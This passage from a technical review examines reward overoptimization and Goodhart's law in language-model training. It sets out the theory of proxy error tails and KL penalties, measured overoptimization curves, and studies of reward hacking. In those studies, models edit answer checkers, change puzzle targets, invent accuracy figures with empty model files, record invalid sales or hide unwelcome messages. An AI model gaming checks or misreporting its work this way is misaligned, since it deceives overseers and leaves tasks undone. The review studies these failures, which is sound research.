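A similar argument works for tilting. For any level c, the average true value under the tilted policy, minus c, has the same sign as the average of exp(βP)(U − c) over the starting policy. By Karlin's theorem, the tilted policy's average true value crosses c no more often as β rises than the average true value at each score does as the score rises. If the average at each score rises and then falls, it can cross c at most once upward and then once downward. The tilted policy's average must follow the same order for every c, so it can change direction at most once.

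Developers can use the repaired claim if they know the shape of r all the way to the top. A measured curve that rises and then falls shows that r turns at least once but does not rule out further turns. In the counterexample, someone who stopped at n = 50 would have seen a rise and a collapse but little sign of the recovery, because the recovery depends on the top 0.1% of outputs.

### Why an output scores so highly

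What happens at the top of the ranking depends on whether the highest scores come from high true value or from large errors. To study this, suppose that the proxy score is the true value plus an error:

P = U + ξ.

Let half of all outputs be good (U = 1) and half bad (U = 0), with an error that does not depend on which they are. Developers keep only outputs that score above a threshold t. A good output needs an error above t − 1 to pass, while a bad one needs an error above t. If T(x) is the probability that an error exceeds x, the share of good outputs among those kept is

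T(t − 1) / [T(t − 1) + T(t)].

So the result depends on how much rarer an error becomes when it must be one unit larger. The table compares a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, an exponential error with T(x) = exp(−2x), and a power-law error with T(x) = 1/(1 + x)³.

| Threshold | Good outputs, normal error | Good outputs, exponential error | Good outputs, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
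| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 89% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 88% | 77% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 100% | 88% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 51% |

At a threshold of 100, a good output needs an error above 99 to pass, and a bad one needs an error above 100. Under the power law, errors above 100 are almost as common as errors above 99, so a good output is barely more likely to pass than a bad one. Under the normal distribution, errors above 100 are vastly rarer than errors above 99, so nearly every output that passes is good. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does under a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

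El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for other distributions of true value, also assuming an independent error. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it levels off as selection gets stronger if the error is exponential. If the error follows a power law, true value rises and then falls back to the average without selection. When true value and error are both normal, true value keeps rising, although its correlation with the score among the selected outputs slowly approaches zero.

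They also let true value and error both follow power laws. If true value has the heavier tail, the score predicts it very well among the top outputs. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation between score and true value among the top outputs becomes negative, though perhaps only under extreme selection. In one of their examples, this happened only when about one candidate in four million was kept.

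When true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, harm can start much earlier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection becomes counterproductive once the fraction kept falls to roughly the error's standard deviation divided by that of true value. If the score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about 14%. To select the top 1% safely, developers would need a correlation of about 0.99995. A high correlation across ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence about the best-scoring ones.

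*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives more general conditions for selection by a threshold. Both of its results require the error to be independent of the true value, and the true value to have a finite average.

In the first result, average true value returns to what it was without selection as the selection threshold t rises. This requires the error to be heavy-tailed, specifically subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of true value must also be thinner than that of the error by more than a factor of t.

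The second result applies when errors are so light-tailed that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio is constant. Under this condition, if true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as optimization pressure increases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a log-normal error, for which they had no proof. In their numerical calculations, true value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. Even if the second rise is real, Kwa and colleagues' first result implies that average true value must eventually return to its starting level, because a log-normal error is subexponential and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's true value is bounded.

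### Useless or harmful?

In the table, the share of good outputs never falls below 50%, even with the power-law error. The same is true of every independent error, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. It is also true of best-of-n, which for n of 2 or more is equivalent to drawing a threshold from a certain distribution and then picking at random among the outputs above it. An independent error can therefore eliminate all the gains from selection, but it cannot make the result worse than a random draw.

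True value can still change direction more than once as optimization pressure increases. Suppose again that half of all outputs are good, and that one output in a thousand, good or bad, receives 100 points by mistake. Ranked from lowest to highest score, the outputs are ordinary bad ones, ordinary good ones, overrated bad ones and overrated good ones. Their true values follow the same 0, 1, 0, 1 pattern as in the counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, so that pattern can arise without a contrived proxy.

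| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that the selected output is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

With ten draws, the selector usually finds a good output and no overrated ones. With a thousand, it often finds one overrated output, which may be bad. With ten thousand, it finds about ten overrated outputs and can choose a good one among them.

Under tilting, by contrast, average true value never falls as β rises, provided the error is independent of true value. The weight exp(β(U + ξ)) is the product of exp(βU) and exp(βξ), so the tilted policy reweights true value and error separately. True value then has the same distribution it would have if the proxy had no error.

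The error still wastes KL divergence. In the example with overrated outputs, at a pressure of β = 0.1, 96% of outputs get the mistaken 100 points and the divergence reaches 6.4, but the share of good outputs rises only from 50% to 52.5%. Training that could distinguish good outputs from overrated ones could have made every output good with a divergence of just 0.69.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

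Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting policy, hoping this will stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that this approach fails when the score is heavy-tailed, because some policy can then reach any chosen average score while staying within any chosen limit on divergence, however small.

Moving a small probability c/t onto outputs that score above t produces such a policy. The move raises the average score by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log[(c/t)/T(t)], where T(t) is now the starting policy's chance of scoring above t. If the tail is heavy, −log T(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

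For example, if T(t) = 1/t³, a policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains about 15 points on average, at a divergence of 0.15. A policy that scores above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of its outputs gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. With an exponential tail, T(t) = exp(−t), each policy would gain about 10 points at a divergence of about 10.

If true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not assume that the error is independent of true value.

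The theorem does not imply that training will find such a policy. According to the paper, these policies are only one of many families that score highly, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum. The theorem is still relevant when the tail looks heavy over the range that optimization can reach.

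A bounded or light-tailed reward removes the problem, but clipping the reward can create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. Clipping its reward removes the agent's incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

They also give a theorem for light tails. If the error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value is unbounded, average true value should grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This follows quickly from the factorization of the tilted policy, but only if that policy exists at every β, which requires a stronger condition than light tails. Suppose that true value is standard normal and the error is exponential with an average of 1. Then average true value under the tilted policy equals β, but it stays below 1 because the sum that normalizes the probabilities becomes infinite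 at β = 1. The theorem does hold for errors with thinner tails than any exponential, such as normally distributed errors.

### When the error depends on true value

Most of the results so far assume that a score's error is independent of the output's true quality, which is often false. If a score cannot exceed 100%, an output that deserves 90% can be overrated by at most 10 points, while a worthless one can be overrated by 100, so the largest errors can occur only on bad outputs. For example, Codex's lookup table was overrated by 97 points, which could not happen to a good compiler. A bounded score has no heavy tail, so the danger in such cases comes entirely from the dependence between error and quality.

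Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without assuming independence. They distinguish four outcomes as selection becomes extreme:

- No Goodhart: true value goes to its maximum, and the score stays correlated with it.
- Benign: true value goes to its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero.
- Weak: average true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
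- Strong: true value goes to its minimum.

Their first case assumes that true value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high threshold m, average true value is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error (a > b). This guarantees that a + c is positive, so true value keeps rising as pressure increases. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

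That conclusion depends on their assumption about the variances. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra point on the threshold lowers average true value by a quarter of a point. The covariance between true value and the score is a + c, which is negative here, so developers could detect this case before any optimization. Under joint normality, average true value is a linear function of the score, so it cannot change direction as the score rises.

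The effect of more pressure is less predictable when tails are light but true value and error are not jointly normal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is unbiased because the error averages zero at every level of true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, since only they can be overrated.

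Keeping roughly the top third of outputs raises the average true value from 0 to 0.74, but keeping only the top 3% lowers it to 0.31. As selection becomes stricter still, the average eventually approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among the outputs that can be overrated, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. This recovery happens at scores that hardly ever occur. The example still supports their main point that light-tailed, unbiased errors do not guarantee unlimited improvement, and the fall from 0.74 to 0.31 is a clear case of overoptimization without heavy tails.

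Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case combines dependence with a heavy tail. True value is exponential with an average of 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x, given a true value of U, is

exp(−U[(x/η)ᵇ⁻¹ − 1]) for x above η.

Here η is the smallest possible error and b sets how quickly the tail thins out. A large error is likely only if U is close to zero. Across all outputs, the error follows a power law, and among outputs with an error above x, the average true value is (η/x)ᵇ⁻¹. With η = 1 and b = 3, 1% of outputs have errors above 10, and the average true value of those outputs is 0.01. Nearly all very high scores come from large errors, so strong selection drives true value towards its minimum of zero, well below what a random draw would give.

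In this case, a lighter error tail makes the outcome worse. The parameter b also controls how closely large errors are tied to low true value, so raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the average true value of outputs with errors above 10 from 0.01 to 0.001. A lighter tail is therefore reassuring only if one also knows which outputs the error affects.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which true value has no lower limit. The proxy's error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. Extreme selection therefore favours worse outputs, and the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit. Developers who checked the proxy only for bias and variance would miss the problem.

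El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulation to show how such errors could arise when an algorithm changes its users. A recommender adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the candidate with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this result as suggestive rather than as evidence about real systems.

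### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

In a 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. The larger reward model's scores for random token strings were more ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Since random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would gain only 0.026 points of reward. Ordinary selection by score gains far more reward at that divergence, so catastrophic Goodhart would have been a poor way to raise the score. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that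 the error is light-tailed.

Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found overoptimization with similar learned judges. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, because outputs a judge greatly overrates may have features people dislike. They also mention that Gao and colleagues' judges may have had heavier tails.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that some discrepancy between proxy and goal is inevitable, because no objective fully captures what developers want and training never satisfies even the stated objective exactly. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and the discrepancy may grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. They consider strong Goodhart, where more optimization makes the real outcome worse,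 a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They call for limiting optimization, by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, because developers cannot know in advance when the harm will begin.

The paper relies on results about tails from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi, and proves no new ones. It treats the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor in the outcome. But in the examples above, it also matters whether the errors depend on true value. Light-tailed errors can cause overoptimization when they do, and heavy-tailed errors cannot push the average true value below its starting level when they don't. Not knowing how thick the tails are is a reason for caution, but it does not make harm likely.

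Maier and colleagues have a stronger case about the breaking point. Developers can sometimes estimate it by measuring the true value of a sample of outputs, as HedgeTune requires. But a sample of a few thousand would miss a turn caused by one output in a million, and no theorem about the number of turns can rule out such a turn unless someone already knows the shape of r at the top.

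## What do measured overoptimization curves look like?

Researchers have to judge outputs at many levels of optimization pressure to measure how true value changes. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. Most later measurements use the same design.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value of an answer. They used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting model's average to zero, and one unit of gold score is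 one standard deviation.

The proxy score kept rising with both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The coefficients a and b (α and β in the paper, renamed because β stands for pressure here) differ from curve to curve. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down later.

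A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* helps explain the square root. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even with a perfect proxy, therefore, the gold score cannot grow faster than the square root of the divergence.

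Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in graphs, so the next table uses invented values: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Draws needed (n) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
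| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.24 |

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/2b = 2, where the divergence is 4 and the gold score is a²/4b = 1. (One of the paper's captions gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) = 4.06, where the divergence is 16.4 and the gold score is bd = 1.01.

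### How much of the shape comes from the formula?

With positive coefficients, both formulas have one peak and then fall without limit, so a good fit to data that only levelled off would not show that scores peak and then decline. The measured gold scores did fall, however.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They tried several forms and kept the one that extrapolated best, although its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which they think is unlikely to be right. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

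A formula can match the peak and still be inaccurate beyond it. Khalaf and colleagues give a toy example in which true value at position x of the proxy's ranking is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), so the average under best-of-n has an exact formula. With true value scaled to a maximum of 1, this average is 0.19 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13. If we choose a and b so that Gao and colleagues' formula has the same peak, it predicts that true value will still be 0.36 above its starting level at n = 100, but the correct figure is 0.08. At n = 60,000 it predicts a loss of 0.65, but the loss cannot exceed 0.19 because true value in the toy example never falls below zero.

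The smooth hump is also an average over many questions, and a single question may not follow it. Gao and colleagues list the answer selected at each n for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy score never fell as n increased, but the gold score rose from −0.52 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 10, where the answer was a sponge. It then fell to −0.34 at n = 100 and rose to 0.55 at n = 30,000, where the answer was a pothole.

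### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep the coefficient a fixed across proxy sizes and let only b fall as the proxy grew. The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. In the example above, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from a divergence of 16 to one of 55 and raises the peak gold score from 1.01 to 1.48.

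More preference data also helped, but proxies of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured the effect of the amount of data using newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, the researchers took the best average gold score at any n up to 8,192. This score grew roughly linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

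That analysis fits only the highest point of each curve, so the fit would be the same whether or not the gold score fell afterwards. The paper's theory doesn't explain a fall either. Its proxy is the average gold score implied by the preference data, which makes the expected gold score always equal the expected proxy score. Overoptimization can occur only when the proxy uses its data less well than this.

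The size of the model being optimized mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the effect of collecting fresh labels. Suppose developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add across stages, the total gold score is k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)), which is bd log k more than in a single stage. With the coefficients above, four stages would raise the score at d = 4.06 from 1.01 to 2.42. They did not test this estimate, and they expect the formula to fail for very short stages.

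### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

In both the table and the measured curves, reinforcement learning peaks at a higher divergence than best-of-n. This does not mean that it applies less pressure or is safer at a given divergence.

Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model produced by the previous step. Without a penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only about as fast as log n. Some of the divergence from reinforcement learning may be unrelated to either score. If training shifts a choice between two equally good phrasings from 50:50 to 99:1, the divergence increases by 0.64. Ten such independent shifts add 6.4, more than the 5.9 from best-of-1,000, without changing either score.

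When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Even within reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence.

### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold model, GPT-4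 compared each summary with a human-written one.

The win rate against the human summaries rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, it peaked after only a quarter of the training data, while the divergence kept increasing. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. No proxy score rose steadily with the divergence. The nearest equivalent to a proxy score is the trained model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs, which had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

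The hump is visible in the data, though Rafailov and colleagues ran each setting only once. The formula for the curve is less certain. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit the data about as well.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that are absent from the preference data. Suppose the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and nothing about C. The DPO loss is as low for a model that puts nearly all its probability on C as for one that splits it evenly between A and B. Training can therefore shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged.

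### Several proxies at once

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score did not fall with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It still fell with the average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty both reduced the fall, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

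*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in gold score under reinforcement learning. It averaged over three runs and used a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy with 1.3 billion. An ensemble that saves computing resources by having three scoring heads share one network reduced the fall.

Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then, because every member had similar error patterns. A cautious ensemble demotes an output that only one member overrates, but leaves it at the top of the proxy's ranking if they all do. A flat gold curve up to 12,500 draws therefore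 does not rule out a fall with more draws.

### Runs that go wrong from the start

Khalaf and colleagues used the data from the 2023 ensemble study, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each setting four times.

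Best-of-n raised the proxy score throughout, as it must by construction. In many runs the gold score rose and then fell, especially with noisy labels and little data. In some it fell from the first extra draw, so a single random answer did best. In others it fell or stayed flat before climbing at high n. Khalaf and colleagues plotted these averages without fitting a curve. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula cannot represent a fall followed by a late rise.

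Immediate declines with larger training sets are surprising, since Gao and colleagues found that more data improved the gold score. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may produce a deceptive early gain, while errors in a proxy trained on more data may appear sooner, but they did not test this explanation.

Their remedy is to tune how strongly selection depends on the proxy. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0, all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can search for the best λ as well as the best n.

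In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy rank the top 5% of 60,000 summaries in reverse, which builds in a hump. From about n = 50 onwards, tuning λ gave results about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n on a measure of how often the chosen summary clearly beat a random one. With the trained proxies, tuned soft best-of-n could match the highest gold score of ordinary best-of-n and then stay nearly level as n grew, so tuning helped mainly by avoiding the loss at large n rather than by raising the peak. Where the proxy was unhelpful from the start, tuning could do no better than ignoring it.

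### Newer models and checkable answers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, the rewards it gave kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores on both the training and test data.

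No gold judge is needed when answers can be checked directly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was right. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so the text used up the limit and left no room for the answer line.

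Another measure of true value in the same experiment stayed almost flat. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model answered 90% of questions and got 55.6% of those right, for an average of 0.10. After training, it answered 11% and got 65.7% of those right, for an average of 0.03. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero, so the average changed little even though training made the model useless for most questions. Neither measure rose and then fell like a gold-model curve, perhaps because this proxy never rewarded correctness.

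A model can become much less accurate even when its reward includes correctness. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. In most runs the combined reward rose while correctness collapsed. One model gave a wrong answer of eight tokens to a problem about remainders. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58% when short answers earned credit only if they were also correct. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

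Li and colleagues also present a curve in which true value rises and then falls, but they calculated it rather than measuring it in a trained language model. Their model chooses between failing, pursuing correctness and pursuing brevity. Pursuing brevity earns 1.1 points on average and pursuing correctness earns 1.01. Under the above-average rule, pursuing correctness first grows at the expense of failing, because the model starts out choosing it far more often than brevity. Pursuing brevity then slowly takes over because it earns slightly more.

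### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model reveals only the proxy errors that it does not share. If both models overrate an answer, the experiment records it as an improvement. This matters for the reasoning judges, which became effective only when their training included the gold judge's reasoning. We cannot tell from their high gold scores alone whether the answers were better or the judges had inherited the gold judge's weaknesses.

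Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the same feedback would have scored this as a success. They also did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

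The design also limits which exploits can occur. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length or a confident tone, from manipulating the judge and from tampering with tests, tools or logs. A model that only writes answers for a reward model to score has no tests to tamper with. The humped curves are therefore evidence mainly about surface features and blind spots in the proxy, and provide little evidence about how often a coding agent would alter its tests. A falling gold score also does not identify the cause, because padding and deliberate deception can lower an average by the same amount.

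Testing a judge with known exploits avoids some of these problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an audit that, before training begins, sends the judge strings such as "Thought process:" with no work and no answer. Accepting this string is always an error, so detecting the error doesn't require a gold model. One judge with 27 billion parameters accepted it on 1.5% of 471 problems. A model that always submitted the string would fail on nearly every problem, but training could still reinforce it on the few where it works. The audit can measure only the exploits its designers thought to include.

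## Do more reinforcement learning and more reasoning lead to more gaming?

Agents that run code and edit files can cheat in ways that the gold-model experiments did not allow. Several research groups have measured whether such agents game more after reinforcement learning or when they have more time to reason.

### Models before and after training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by unintended means.

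| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
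| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highest |
| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

They tested four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, developers made the second model from the first mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 gamed 56% more than its predecessor V3.

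Gaming increased by 301% in the data-entry and coding tasks, which the researchers class together as coding, and by 43% in the other five settings. These are relative changes, so a 301% increase is possible only where the initial rate was below 25%. Some of the increase also reflects skill, because models in the data-entry task sometimes made too little progress to cheat before they had reinforcement learning.

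In several of these settings, as in ImpossibleBench, the theory predicts that gaming will rise. No agent can complete the coding tasks as intended or reach the sales quota with valid sales, so an agent loses little or no honest score by gaming. The results are weaker evidence about tasks that an honest agent can pass.

Each pair also provides only two levels of pressure. Two levels are enough to test the weaker prediction that an agent games at least as much under some pressure as under none, but they can't distinguish a rate that kept rising from one that rose and then partly fell. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open how the rate changes during training. They also could not tell whether the models learned to exploit flawed graders during training or whether reinforcement learning teaches a general style of reasoning that leads to gaming.

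*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also compared DeepSeek models and found a much larger gap. It gave agents multi-step jobs, such as analysing logs or training a small model, that they could finish honestly or by a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the trained model. R1-Zero then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

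The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. These are consistent with about 275 runs per model, with roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of job is harder to trust. Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 on each of four types, but with about 70 runs per type, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%.

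The comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning either. V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 then went mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may game more than V3 because reinforcement learning increased its gaming, because fine-tuning reduced V3's, or both. Thaman therefore treats the result as evidence about whole training pipelines. Measuring the pretrained model on the same jobs might separate the effects of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, though that model may be too weak an agent to finish them.

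### Training the same model from different starts

Khalifa and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could make cleaner comparisons. Their test, Countdown-Code, is an arithmetic puzzle with an answer checker that the model can edit. They first applied reinforcement learning to eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

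Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that cheated, had to reach 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning, gaming rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had cheated without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

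When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, gaming stayed near zero throughout and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating. The reinforcement learning was identical, so the amount of optimization pressure alone does not determine how much a model games.

Exponential tilting explains part of this, since it cannot introduce an exploit that the starting model never produces, but it doesn't explain how far gaming rose. With a pass-or-fail grader, tilting should keep the gaming rate on a puzzle at or below the share of the starting model's passing answers that were gamed. That share can be 100% on a puzzle the model never solves honestly, so hard puzzles could account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, though it could learn to solve most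 of them, and its honest success rate fell as cheating increased. As in Moya and colleagues' experiment with copied hints, training changed the mix of honest and gamed answers among passing answers.

A further experiment varied the share of cheating examples among 2,000 fine-tuning examples. A larger starting share led to earlier gaming in all three small models tested, but raised the final level of gaming only in some. In Llama 3.2 3B, gaming eventually reached about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at around 50% with the larger ones.

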